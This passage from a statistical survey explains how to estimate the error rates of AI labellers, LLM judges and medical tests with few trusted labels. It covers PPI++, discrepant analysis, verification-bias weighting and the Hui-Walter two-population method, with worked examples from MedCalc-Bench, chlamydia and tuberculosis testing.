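The first term is tiny when $N$ is large. In the second, $Y-F$ is zero wherever the judge is right, so its variance is the judge's error rate minus the square of the judge's bias. In the example, this variance is $0.12-0.04^2$, or about 0.118, while a direct audit has $\operatorname{Var}(Y)=0.8\times0.2=0.16$. With 200 human labels, the standard error is 2.47 percentage points for PPI and 2.83 for the direct audit.

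Plain PPI doesn't help when the judge is weaker than the model. The judge's bias can't be larger than its error rate $r$, so the variance of $Y-F$ is at least $r(1-r)$. If $r$ is at least the model's error rate $e$ and no more than 50%, then $r(1-r)$ is at least $e(1-e)$, which is the variance of a direct audit. If a model is right 95% of the time and its judge wrongly accepts 5% of all answers and wrongly rejects another 5%, PPI needs about twice as many labels as a direct audit.

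*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}Y_j+\lambda\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}F_j\right).$$

With $\lambda=0$ this is the direct audit, and with $\lambda=1$ it is plain PPI. The bracket shows whether the sample is typical. If the judge accepts 86% of the sample but 84% of everything, the sample probably has too many correct answers in it, and the auditor should lower the estimate somewhat. The best weight is

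$$\lambda^*=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,F)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(F)},$$

which is about 0.65 in the example, so the adjustment would be about 1.3 points.

With the best weight and unlimited judge grades, the variance is $1-\rho^2$ times that of a direct audit, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's grade and the truth. The number of human labels needed for a given precision is multiplied by the same factor. The judge in the example has $\rho^2=0.36$, so the audit needs 36% fewer human labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives formulas for planning such studies and warns that an auditor who treats the judge's grades as true labels when choosing the sample size will collect too few human labels.

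These statistical methods are not very new. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that plain PPI is what survey statisticians call the difference estimator, and that PPI++ corresponds to the generalized regression estimator, which dates from the 1970s.

### PPI compared with error-rate correction

The same judge looked useless in the last section. With 200 human labels, the Rogan-Gladen correction had a standard error of 3.84 points, against 2.28 for PPI++ with the best weight. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that plain PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ is at least as precise as plain PPI. Both results assume that the samples are large and that the labelled answers are a random sample of those under audit.

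This is because Rogan-Gladen uses the 200 randomly chosen labels only to measure the judge's sensitivity $s$ and false-positive rate $a$, and ignores the direct estimate of accuracy that the labels also contain. A maximum-likelihood estimate also models the error rates, but it fits $s$, $a$ and the accuracy together using all the data, and is as precise as PPI++ in large samples.

Choi and colleagues found that judges reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings, but their label-efficiency formula assumes the Rogan-Gladen correction. With PPI++ and the best weight, the judge would not have increased that number in any of the other 50 pairings, though some of the savings would probably have been small.

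Rogan-Gladen is still the better choice when the labelled answers come from another source and the share of correct answers among them differs from the share in the set being graded. Suppose the auditor reuses an old calibration set in which half the answers are wrong, and the judge's $s$ and $a$ haven't changed. The judge accepts 67.5% of that set, so its measured bias is +17.5 points. PPI would subtract this from 84% and report an accuracy of 66.5%, while Rogan-Gladen would still give the correct 80%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* leaves such differences between the two sets to future work.

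In that paper's simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI intervals. When the judge was right on only 60% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. The researchers then estimated how often people on Chatbot Arena preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using human votes on a random tenth of the comparisons and verdicts from GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 on the rest. Over 1,000 random splits, the average 90% interval was 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with plain PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen.

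The experiment should have included a human-only baseline. Each calibration set had between 41 and 49 votes. By the usual formula, a plain average of that many votes has a 90% interval about 23 to 26 percentage points wide. So even with the best method, the judges apparently didn't reduce the number of human votes needed. They were poor judges of this data, with $s-a$ between 0.14 and 0.46.

### The factor-of-two limit

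Dorner and colleagues prove that a cleverer method could not get much more out of a weak judge. Their first theorem shows that, given $n$ pairs of judge grade and true label plus any number of further judge grades, no unbiased method has a lower variance than PPI with the best weight. The proof uses the Cramér-Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates. The model's accuracy and the judge's two error rates describe the data completely, and the bound for the accuracy equals the variance of optimally weighted PPI.

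The second theorem shows that the correlation satisfies $\rho^2\le 0.5$ if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are. Together, the two theorems mean that such a judge can cut the number of true labels needed by at most half.

Counting errors shows why there is a limit. Suppose the model gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong. A judge that is no more accurate gives at least 200 wrong verdicts, which do the least damage if they are all rejections of correct answers. The judge then rejects 400 answers, half of them correct, and every answer it accepts is correct. The remaining variance is $0.4\times0.25=0.10$, compared with 0.16 without a judge, so the auditor still needs 62.5% of the labels that would be needed without one. For a model that is 99% accurate, the same calculation gives 50.5%. The published proof reaches this case by calculus.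 It holds the two accuracies fixed, shows that the correlation is greatest when the judge either rejects all the wrong answers or accepts them all, and checks both cases. Accepting them all never gives $\rho^2$ above 1/9.

For a model with 80% accuracy, a direct audit needs $0.16/0.02^2=400$ human labels to reach a standard error of 2 points. By the theorem, an audit that also uses a judge no more accurate than the model needs at least 200. The count above gives a stricter minimum of 250. In general, such a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most $2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's accuracy, so the saving approaches one half only for models that are almost always right.

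These figures are for the best possible judge, and real judges did worse. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B graded models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet down to Llama 2 7B. The factor was often well below 2, and exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It also stayed below 2 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 picked the better of two chatbot replies. Replacing yes-or-no grades with the judge's probability for each answer raised the factor somewhat, but not to 2 for the strongest models. All of these factors assume unlimited judge grades and a known best weight. The models are from 2023 and 2024, so the measurements are dated, but the theorem doesn't depend on the models used.

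The theorem assumes yes-or-no grades, uniform random sampling, and an audit method that ignores the content of the questions. An auditor who stratifies the sample, or uses the content to predict where the judge fails, might do somewhat better.

### When a judge is worth using

Halving the number of expert labels would save a lot of specialist time. If a specialist needs half an hour per answer, 400 labels take 200 hours. The best possible weak judge would save 75 of those hours for the 80% model, and the auditor would save them again with each new release. But the audit would still need hundreds of expert labels.

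The limit also applies to fewer cases than "a model better than its judge" suggests, because it depends on how often the judge's verdicts are right rather than how often the judge answers the questions correctly itself. These two accuracies are equal when each question has two possible answers and the judge grades by comparing the model's answers with its own. With more options, the judge and the model can pick different wrong answers, and the judge then correctly rejects the model's answer without knowing the right one. In the MMLU-Pro experiment, Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers were right slightly more often than the answers were, so the factor-of-two limit doesn't apply to that pair.

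Judges can also be clearly better at grading than the model is at answering. Checking may be easier than answering, or there may be enough data to train a specialized grader. Many applications also use small, cheap models, which leading models can grade well. In these cases only the first theorem applies, and the judge can save many labels. For the 80% model, a judge that is right on 95% of both correct and incorrect answers would reduce the 400 labels to about 107, and one that is right on 99% of both would reduce them to about 24.

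The last section showed that a judge can be right most of the time and still be of little use. This is possible even for an unbiased judge, such as one that accepts 95% of a model's answers at random when 95% of them are correct. Dorner and colleagues recommend averaging the judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect answers. For any judge that does better than chance, their bound on this average implies that $\rho^2$ can't exceed $s-a$. A judge therefore can't halve the number of labels needed unless its acceptance rate is at least 50 points higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

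### Too few labels to know how good the judge is

A sample as small as 24 labels should worry an auditor. If the judge errs on 1% of answers, there is a 79% chance that a sample of 24 contains none of its errors. Plain PPI then makes no correction and estimates the uncertainty of that correction as zero. But 24 agreements are compatible with a judge error rate of up to 11.7%, by the binomial limit from the first section.

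PPI++ has a related problem, because the auditor has to estimate the best weight from the same scarce labels. *PPI++* uses large-sample theory, in which the method is never worse than a direct audit. Mani and colleagues calculated how it performs in small samples, assuming unlimited judge grades. If the grades are pure noise, the ideal weight is zero, but the estimated weight rarely is, and this adds variance. With $n$ labels and cross-fitting, where each half of the labels supplies the weight for the other half, the variance is $1+2/(n-2)$ times that of a direct audit. That is 11% more with 20 labels and 1% more with 200.

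So the judge has to be good enough to offset the error added by estimating how good it is. For normally distributed grades, PPI++ beats a direct audit only if the correlation is above $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, or above $1/\sqrt{n/2-2}$ with cross-fitting. With 20 labels these thresholds are 0.24 and 0.35, and with 200 they are 0.07 and 0.10. The formula for yes-or-no grades is more complicated, but the pattern is similar. The judge in the running example has a correlation of 0.6, which is well above the threshold for an auditor with a few hundred labels.

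The confidence intervals are a bigger concern than the lost precision. Without cross-fitting, the standard PPI++ interval is always narrower than that of a direct audit, even when the estimate is less precise. The estimate is also slightly biased, by about 2.2 points with 20 labels and 0.2 points with 200 in the running example. Mani and colleagues tested the method on data from AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, where predictions and true labels had a correlation of 0.81. With 20 labels, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than those from cross-fitting or from labels alone. Cross-fitting removes the bias and is probably the safer default below about 50 labels.

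### Letting the method choose which labels to check

All of these guarantees require random sampling. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) instead sends people the cases where a judge picking the better of two replies is most likely to be wrong. It estimates the probability that each verdict matches human preference, uses trusted verdicts to update the estimates for similar uncertain ones, and asks people about uncertain cases. It repeats this until the estimates settle, then reverses the verdicts that are probably wrong.

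AURA's measured gains varied widely between judges. On 2,949 coding comparisons, GPT-5.4 agreed with the human choice 63.9% of the time, and AURA raised this to 67.2% using about 101 human labels. Four standard machine-learning methods given 590 labels made the verdicts worse. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker judge, agreement rose from 53.7% to 77.7%, though results varied by almost 10 points between runs.

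AURA's convergence theorem guarantees that the procedure settles into a stable state, under assumptions that include a shrinking budget for passing evidence between similar cases. The theorem doesn't bound the share of labels that remain wrong in that state. In an experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the full method raised agreement from 63.6% to 66.9%. Without the evidence-passing step, the method lowered agreement to 53.4%. Choosing the human checks at random instead of by uncertainty gave 66.4%, so the adaptive selection contributed only about half a point.

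The labels that AURA collects can't be used directly as an audit, because people see a disproportionate share of difficult cases. ATLAS, described in the last section, avoids this problem by choosing items with known probabilities and weighting them accordingly. Another option is to treat AURA's output as the judge's grades and apply PPI with a separate random sample. If the model is trained on the labelled data, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) gives valid intervals without setting aside some of the labels just for training. But measuring the final 67.2% directly, with a standard error of 2 points, would take about 550 randomly chosen labels, more than five times as many as AURA used to reach it.

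## Checking only the disputed labels

Another way to save expert time is to have a second model label every item and send experts only those where the two labels differ. Experts find many errors per hour this way. But they never see the items where both models gave the same wrong answer, so their results can't show how common such errors are.

### The MedCalc-Bench audit

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) audited MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether language models can compute medical scores from patient notes. The labeller here is the pipeline that produced the benchmark's answer key. GPT-3.5 matched notes to questions, GPT-4 extracted facts such as age and lab values, and Python scripts computed the score from those facts.

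The reference was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, with access to web search and code execution. It answered each of the 1,047 test questions five times without seeing the original label, and could reply that the note didn't contain enough information. An answer became the new label if at least four of the five runs agreed, or if three agreed and a fourth was very close.

This produced 887 new labels. The new label matched the original to within 5% on 601 items and differed by more than that on 220. Gemini found the question unanswerable on another 66, bringing the total to 286 disputed items. The remaining 160 items got no new label because the runs disagreed too much.

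Some of the original errors were obvious. GPT-4 had apparently confused albumin with hemoglobin in one note, and one script counted part of a coma score twice. One question asked for a correction meant for patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

Three physicians, all authors on the paper, then worked out the answers to 50 disputed items. Each item went to one physician, who answered it without seeing either label. The original label matched the physician's answer on 10 of the 50 items, and the new label matched on 37.

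This is good evidence that the new labels are better than the old ones. Where the two sets agree, they are almost always right or wrong together, so the difference in accuracy comes from the disputed items. If the 50 are typical of all 286, the new labels are right on about 154 more of the 887 items, a gain of 17 percentage points.

The evidence on how often the original labels are wrong is weaker. Ye and colleagues put the figure at 27% or more, which is the share of all items that were disputed (286 of 1,047). But the physicians agreed with the original label on 10 of the 50 disputed items they checked. If the original label is wrong on 80% of all disputed items, there are about 229 errors, or 22% of the test set. Part of the gap between 27% and 22% comes from different tolerances. Scores of 4 and 5 for the same item counted as a dispute, but for most whole-number scores, a label within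 one point of the physician's answer counted as correct.

Even 22% may be too high for the disputed items alone. The paper variously describes the 50 items as those with the largest disagreements, a sample from a list ranked by disagreement, and representative of all 286. If the physicians mostly saw the largest disagreements, the original labels were probably right more often on the other disputed items. The overall error rate could still be 27% or higher, but only if enough of the 761 undisputed items were mislabeled.

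The physicians checked none of those 761. An appendix to the paper counts the old and new labels as matching on all of them, although 160 have no new label. The other 601 do match, but the design gives no upper bound on how many of those labels are wrong.

The two pipelines could quite plausibly share errors. The physicians commented that many notes cover several visits over weeks or months, while the question doesn't specify which moment to score. Scoring rules also change. Older US guidance for converting methadone doses to morphine equivalents multiplied high doses by 12, and current guidance uses 4.7. If both pipelines picked the wrong visit or the wrong rule, their labels would match. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a majority vote among five runs of one model would not catch a rule the model consistently misreads.

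An earlier stage of the audit doesn't settle the matter either. Gemini reviewed the original labels along with the facts GPT-4 had extracted, and flagged 279 labels, close to the 286 disputed later. The same model did both reviews, so it could have missed the same errors twice. A physician agreed with all seven flags he checked, but he too looked only at labels Gemini had questioned.

Checking a small random sample of the matching items would have helped a lot. If physicians had checked 50 of the 601 and found no errors, the binomial upper limit on the error rate would be 5.8%, or about 35 wrong labels, which is 3.3% of the test set.

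The unchecked items also affect what the new labels can be used for. Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, and 16 to 23 points higher against the new ones. Most of the new labels are Gemini's answers, so some of the increase could come from models making the same mistakes as Gemini. The researchers also trained two copies of a small model, one on each set of labels. The copy trained on the new labels did 13.5 points better on the 50 physician-labelled items, but only 8.7 points better on all 887 items, which were graded against the new labels. The 50 items came from the disputed group, where the choice of training labels matters most.

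### What settling the disputes does to the estimate

Suppose experts settle every disagreement correctly. As before, the labeller is wrong on a share $e$ of the items, the reference on a share $r$, and both on a share $c$. With two possible labels, the items that both get wrong are matches, so the experts never see them. They find only the errors that the labeller made alone, and their estimate of its error rate is

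$$\hat e=e-c.$$

The error rate estimated from the disputed labels alone is too low by exactly $c$, the share of items on which both labelers gave the same wrong label. Reviewing the disputes more carefully doesn't help. With more than two possible labels, both labelers can be wrong and still disagree, and $c$ doesn't include those items.

Having experts settle the disputes often gives a worse estimate of the labeller's error rate than the raw disagreement rate, $d=e+r-2c$. The raw rate leaves out the shared errors, but it also counts the $r-c$ errors that the reference made alone, and these two mistakes partly cancel. The experts remove the second mistake and leave the first. The raw rate is off by $|r-2c|$ and the settled rate by $c$, so settling the disputes improves the estimate only if $c<r/3$, that is, if the labeller shares fewer than a third of the reference's errors.

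For example, if the reference is wrong on 5% of the items and the labeller shares half of those errors, the raw disagreement rate equals the labeller's true error rate. After the experts settle every dispute, the estimate is 2.5 points too low.

In *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) similarly conclude that, for medical tests, neither the raw figures nor those calculated after settling the disputed results are guaranteed to be closer to the truth.

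### Chlamydia tests in the 1990s

Hawkins and colleagues wrote during a dispute over new DNA-amplification tests for chlamydia. The usual reference was cell culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from a patient's sample. Culture misses some infections, so when a new test detected one of these, the result counted as a false positive.

Laboratories dealt with this through discrepant analysis. They ran a further test on the samples that were positive on the new test but negative in culture, and reclassified the confirmed ones as infected. Then they recalculated the new test's sensitivity (the share of infected people it detects) and specificity (the share of uninfected people who test negative on it).

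Under this procedure, sensitivity and specificity can only stay the same or go up, because each confirmed sample turns an apparent false positive into a correct detection. This would happen even if the laboratory tossed a coin instead of running a further test. In a hypothetical example from Hawkins and colleagues, the new test is positive for 1,800 of 2,000 reference-positive samples and negative for 400 of 1,000 reference-negative ones, so its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 40%. If a coin toss "confirms" half of the 600 disputed positives, sensitivity rises to 91.3% and specificity to 57.1%.

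Real evaluations show increases too. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, re-testing the disputed samples raised the measured specificity of a laboratory's own DNA test from 88.6% to 93.6%, and its sensitivity from 93.6% to 94.5%. The new figures may well be more accurate, but the increase alone is not evidence that they are.

In *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, Hadgu (1996) argued that the method overstates both sensitivity and specificity even when the further test is perfect, and that laboratories shouldn't use it to evaluate tests. In *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, Lipman and Astles (1998) also found that the bias usually favours the new test. In practice the further test was often far from perfect, and often used the same amplification method as the new test, so the two could make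 the same mistakes.

Green, Black and Johnson (1998) defended the method in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, comparing it with the realistic alternative of trusting culture alone. They concluded that discrepant analysis estimates specificity with little bias, generally less than culture does. They were more cautious about sensitivity, where the result depends heavily on whether culture ever gives false positives.

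Suppose 100 of 2,000 people are infected. Culture detects 70 of them, and the new test detects 63 of those 70 and 27 of the other 30. The new test also gives false positives for 19 of the 1,900 uninfected people. Its true sensitivity is 90% and its true specificity is 99%. The laboratory then uses a perfect test to re-test the samples that are positive on the new test but negative on culture.

| | True value | Culture as reference | After re-testing |
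|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity, if culture has no false positives | 90.0% | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| Sensitivity, if culture has 19 other false positives | 90.0% | 70.8% | 77.6% |
| Specificity, in either case | 99.0% | 97.6% | 99.0% |

Re-testing corrects the specificity almost exactly, as Green and colleagues claimed. But the sensitivity estimate falls by 15 points if culture wrongly flags 1% of uninfected people. Those 19 people count as infections that the new test missed, and the laboratory doesn't re-test them because they were negative on the new test. The estimate is then too low, so re-testing only one kind of disagreement doesn't always bias the results in favour of the new test.

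Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, rejected the defence. He used a published example to argue that the overestimates, including those of specificity, could be large enough to matter clinically. He also objected on principle that a new test should have no part in determining who is infected, whereas in discrepant analysis its result decides which samples are tested again.

Hadgu's objection to the method in principle is stronger than his claim about the size of the bias, which depends on the tests and on how common the infection is. The FDA is also critical of the method and gives its problems special attention in its 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*. Some recent evaluations still re-test disputed samples but keep the results out of the performance figures. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, for example,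 reports the re-tests separately and calculates accuracy from the original comparison. This avoids the bias from selective re-testing but leaves the errors in the original reference.

### Sampling the labels that match

The general problem is verification bias, which can arise when only some items get a trusted label and those items aren't representative. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* calls adjusting for it "imperative" and gives discrepant testing as an example. The remedy is to check a random sample from every group and weight each group by its size.

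Suppose an AI system has produced 10,000 labels, of which 9,500 match the reference and 500 don't. Experts review all 500 and find that the AI was wrong on 300. If the audit stopped there, the apparent error rate would be 3%. But the experts also check a random sample of 200 matching labels and find 6 wrong.

| Group | Labels | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
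| Differs from reference | 500 | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Matches reference | 9,500 | 200 | 6 | 285 |
| Total | 10,000 | 700 | 306 | 585 |

The estimated error rate is now 5.85%, nearly twice the first figure. The weighting is the same as in a direct audit that sorts answers by confidence, except that the groups now depend on agreement with the reference. Medical statisticians have used a related correction since Begg and Greenes published one for diagnostic tests in 1983. Within each group, the choice of items to check must be unrelated to whether their labels are right. If experts skip the matching labels that look hard to judge, the weights no longer correct the bias. The method doesn't assume that the labeller and the reference err independently, but it does assume that the experts are right.

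The experts checked every disputed label, so all the uncertainty in this example comes from the matching ones. Finding 6 errors in 200 matching labels gives a 95% interval of 1.1% to 6.4% for that group's error rate, which puts the overall error rate between about 4% and 9%. Each error found among the 200 adds almost half a percentage point to the estimated overall error rate.

Hawkins and colleagues worked out the standard errors for a medical version of this design. In their invented data, the new test and the reference disagree on 800 of 3,000 samples. A laboratory that used 800 perfect tests to settle every dispute would report a sensitivity of 98.6%. If it instead used the same 800 tests on 200 random samples from each of the four combinations of results, it would report 95.6%, with a margin of about 1.4 points by their calculation, and would avoid the bias from leaving out the matches.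 They estimate that checking the new test against the perfect one, without using the reference, would take about 1,450 tests for the same precision.

### How many matching labels to check

In the example of 10,000 labels, 60% of the disputed labels were wrong, compared with 3% of the sampled matching ones, so experts find about 20 times as many errors per hour by checking disputes. An auditor who mainly wants to repair the labels should start there, which is a good reason for Ye and colleagues to have spent their physicians' time on disputed labels.

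The 700 checks in the example are poorly divided for estimating the error rate. They give a standard error of about 1.15 points, while a random sample of 700 labels, with no second model, would give about 0.89. The best division would be roughly 90 disputed labels and 610 matching ones, for a standard error of about 0.7. Because the disputed group is only 5% of the total, checking more than the first hundred or so disputed labels hardly improves the estimate.

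Confirming that shared errors are very rare takes a lot of work. Suppose only 0.1% of the matching labels are wrong. A sample of 200 matching labels then has about an 82% chance of containing no errors. In that case, the auditor can only conclude, at 95% confidence, that the error rate among matches is below 1.5%. That still allows an overall error rate of up to 4.4%, compared with a true rate of about 3.1%. To show that fewer than 10 of the 9,500 matching labels are wrong, experts would need to check about 2,500 of them without finding an error, which is five times the work of reviewing all the disputes. Whether the extra checking is worthwhile depends on whether the difference between 3% and 4.4% matters for the decision.

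### Checking only the problems that models fail

Auditors sometimes select items by how often models fail them. OpenAI did this in its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems that uses automated tests to grade solutions. It examined 138 problems that models often failed and found flaws in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed. But the 59.4% doesn't describe all 500 problems, because the audit didn't cover the other 362.

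Tests that reject correct solutions are probably less common among those 362 problems than among the 138, since they make models fail, which would tend to put a problem in the smaller group. Tests that accept wrong solutions make models appear to succeed, so an audit of failures will tend to miss them. Finding them requires sampling the problems that models usually pass.

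## Two tuberculosis tests and no true diagnosis

The methods described so far all need some trusted labels to turn disagreements into an error rate. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests without knowing who is ill. Everyone in two groups takes both tests. The disease must be more common in one group than in the other, and the two tests must err independently.

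### Why one group isn't enough

When one group takes two tests, each person is positive on both, only the first, only the second, or neither. The four counts add up to the size of the group, so only three are free to vary. But there are five unknowns: each test's sensitivity, each test's false-positive rate, and the share of people who are infected.

Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, describe 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada who were tested for the parasite Strongyloides. A stool examination was positive for 40 people, a blood test for 125, and both for 38. If the stool examination is always right, 25% of the refugees are infected and the blood test wrongly flags 87 of the 122 who aren't. If the blood test is always right, 77% are infected and the stool examination misses 87 of those 125. Both explanations,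 and many others, fit the data exactly.

A second group adds three more free counts. If each test has the same error rates in both groups, the second group adds only one unknown, the share of its members who are infected. There are then six free counts for six unknowns.

### From the counts to the error rates

Hui and Walter's example compares the Mantoux test, the standard skin test for tuberculosis, with the newer tine test in two groups of people, one from a school district in the southern United States and the other from the Missouri State Sanatorium.

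| Group | Both positive | Only Mantoux positive | Only tine positive | Both negative | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| School district | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 | 555 |
| Sanatorium | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 | 1,322 |

They used maximum likelihood, but with as many equations as unknowns, solving the equations directly gives the same answer. Let $p_g$ be the infected share of group $g$, with 1 for the school district and 2 for the sanatorium. If the Mantoux test has sensitivity $s_M$ and false-positive rate $a_M$, the share of the group that tests positive on it follows the same formula as a judge's acceptance rate:

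$$M_g=a_M+(s_M-a_M)\,p_g.$$

The share $T_g$ that tests positive on the tine test follows the same formula with $s_T$ and $a_T$. Because the tests err independently, the share that tests positive on both is $B_g=s_Ms_Tp_g+a_Ma_T(1-p_g)$. If the two results had nothing at all to do with each other, this share would be $M_gT_g$. The excess over that is

$$B_g-M_gT_g=(s_M-a_M)(s_T-a_T)\,p_g(1-p_g),$$

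which is 2.39% in the school district and 18.56% in the sanatorium. From the first group to the second, the share of positives rises by 66.20 points on the Mantoux test and 65.75 points on the tine test. By the formula for $M_g$, each rise equals the test's $s-a$ times $p_2-p_1$. Dividing each group's excess by the product of the two rises therefore cancels the tests' error rates and leaves

$$k_g=\frac{p_g(1-p_g)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

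Here $k_1$ is 0.0549 and $k_2$ is 0.4264. Solving the two equations for the infected shares gives

$$p_2-p_1=\frac{1}{\sqrt{4k_1+(1+k_2-k_1)^2}},\qquad p_1+p_2=1-(k_2-k_1)(p_2-p_1).$$

The two groups' infection rates differ by 0.690 and sum to 0.744, so about 2.7% of the school group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group are infected. For the Mantoux test, $s_M-a_M$ is $0.662/0.690$, or 0.959. The test's false-positive rate is $3.24\%-0.959\times2.68\%$, or about 0.7%, and its sensitivity is 96.6%. The same steps give the tine test's rates. Standard errors are in brackets.

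| | Mantoux | Tine |
|---|---:|---:|
| False-positive rate | 0.7% (0.4) | 1.6% (0.6) |
| Share of infected people missed | 3.4% (0.7) | 3.1% (0.6) |
| Share missed among 362 patients with a positive culture | 3.0% (0.9) | 3.3% (0.9) |

The last row is a check against trusted labels. In the sanatorium study, 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis had taken both tests, and the share each test missed was close to Hui and Walter's estimate. The agreement is encouraging, but it gives no information about false positives, and the patients came from the same study as the second group.

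Simply treating the Mantoux test as the truth would have worked almost as well on these data. By that standard, the tine test wrongly flags 9 of 537 people in the school district (1.7%) and misses 31 of 918 in the sanatorium (3.4%). The assumption causes little error here because hardly anyone in the first group is infected and most people in the second are. Hui and Walter's method is more useful when there are no groups with such extreme infection rates.

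### What the assumptions do

$B_g$ follows from the two tests' separate error rates only if their errors are independent. Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Independence is harder to defend in their own example, because both tests measure a skin reaction to tuberculin, a substance derived from the bacteria. If 10% of infected people didn't react to tuberculin and got the same results as uninfected people, the method would count them as uninfected. With the same table, the Mantoux test would then miss 13% of infected people, but the method would still report 3.4%. The best evidence against this scenario is the 362 patients with a positive culture, whose diagnosis didn't depend on either skin test.

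If the error rates differed between the groups, the second group would bring five new unknowns instead of one. Error rates can differ a lot between studies. Lunn and Johnson (1978), in *Comparison of the tine and Mantoux tuberculin tests*, gave both tests to 307 people and got positive readings from 59% of the Mantoux tests but 3.9% of the tine tests, with another 15.5% doubtful. With Hui and Walter's error rates, the two tests would flag the same share of any group to within a percentage point. Some of the difference may come from how the studies defined a positive reading, which also affects error rates.

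The groups must also differ in how common the disease is, or the second table adds no new information. *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test* reports a study of a parasitic disease in African livestock. The researchers had planned to treat live animals and animals at the abattoir as two groups, but the disease turned out to be about as common in both. They therefore merged the groups and relied partly on prior knowledge of one test's accuracy.

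The symmetry that Platanios and colleagues pointed out also applies here. Taking the negative square root in the solution reverses all the labels, so that 97.3% of the school group is infected and the Mantoux test detects 0.7% of infected people while flagging 96.6% of uninfected people. To exclude this solution, the auditor has to assume that at least one of the tests does better than chance.

### Two graders and two batches

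For AI labels, the tests become a labeller and a reference, and the groups become two batches of items. Suppose two models mark posts as spam or legitimate. One batch contains posts that users reported, and the other contains posts picked at random. The auditor needs to know that the batches contain different shares of spam, but not what those shares are. No person has to label anything, and the models can label so many posts that sampling error almost disappears.

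Batches that differ only in their share of spam are hard to find. Users probably report the most blatant spam, which is also the easiest to detect. Suppose two equally good models err independently and each wrongly flags 5% of legitimate posts. Each catches 95% of the spam in the reported batch, which is half spam, but only 80% in the random batch, which is 10% spam. The method would estimate their sensitivity at 96.5%, which is higher than it is in either batch.

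Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, applied the method to ordinary machine-learning classifiers and compared its estimates with the true labels. Their first dataset covered 569 breast tumours. They trained a random forest and a support vector machine, two standard kinds of classifier, on 200 tumours and tested them on the other 369. To make the errors independent, they gave each classifier different measurements. The data had no natural groups, so they split the tumours into two groups with a clustering method.

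The estimated error rates were fairly accurate. The random forest missed 21% of malignant tumours, against an estimate of 31%. The support vector machine missed about 45%, and the estimate was also about 45%. All four 95% intervals for the classifiers' error rates contained the true values. The estimated shares of malignant tumours in the two groups were less accurate. They were 82% and 3.5%, while the true shares were 63.5% and 12.2%, and neither interval contained the true share.

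The second experiment used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The classifiers again read different columns, and the groups were women and men.

| | Estimated | True |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression, false-positive rate | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Logistic regression, high earners missed | 39.2% | 55.4% |
| Random forest, false-positive rate | 1.0% | 9.4% |
| Random forest, high earners missed | 20.7% | 47.7% |

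Every estimate is too low, and none of the four intervals contains the true value. Together with the estimated shares of high earners, these figures imply that the random forest mislabels about 6% of people, when it actually mislabels about 19%. Slote and Lee state that the intervals contained the true values in both experiments, but their results contradict this.

At least one assumption clearly failed, because the classifiers' error rates weren't the same for women and men. If the true overall rates in the table had held for women, logistic regression would have flagged about 10% of them as high earners, but it flagged 5.8%. The classifiers may also have shared errors, as NELL's did, even though they read different columns, because someone can look like a low earner in every column and still earn a lot.

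Slote and Lee's online version handles items that arrive one at a time. After each new item, it re-sorts all the items so far into two groups, updates the counts and solves the equations. On the tumour data, the formulas were so unstable at first that Slote and Lee left out the first 250 steps. Over the last 200 steps, the estimated share of malignant tumours in one group was off by an average of 35 percentage points (the true share was 11%), and the estimate of the support vector machine's false-positive rate was off by 10 points (the true rate was 18%). This version also gives no confidence intervals, which Slote and Lee recognize as a problem for practical use.

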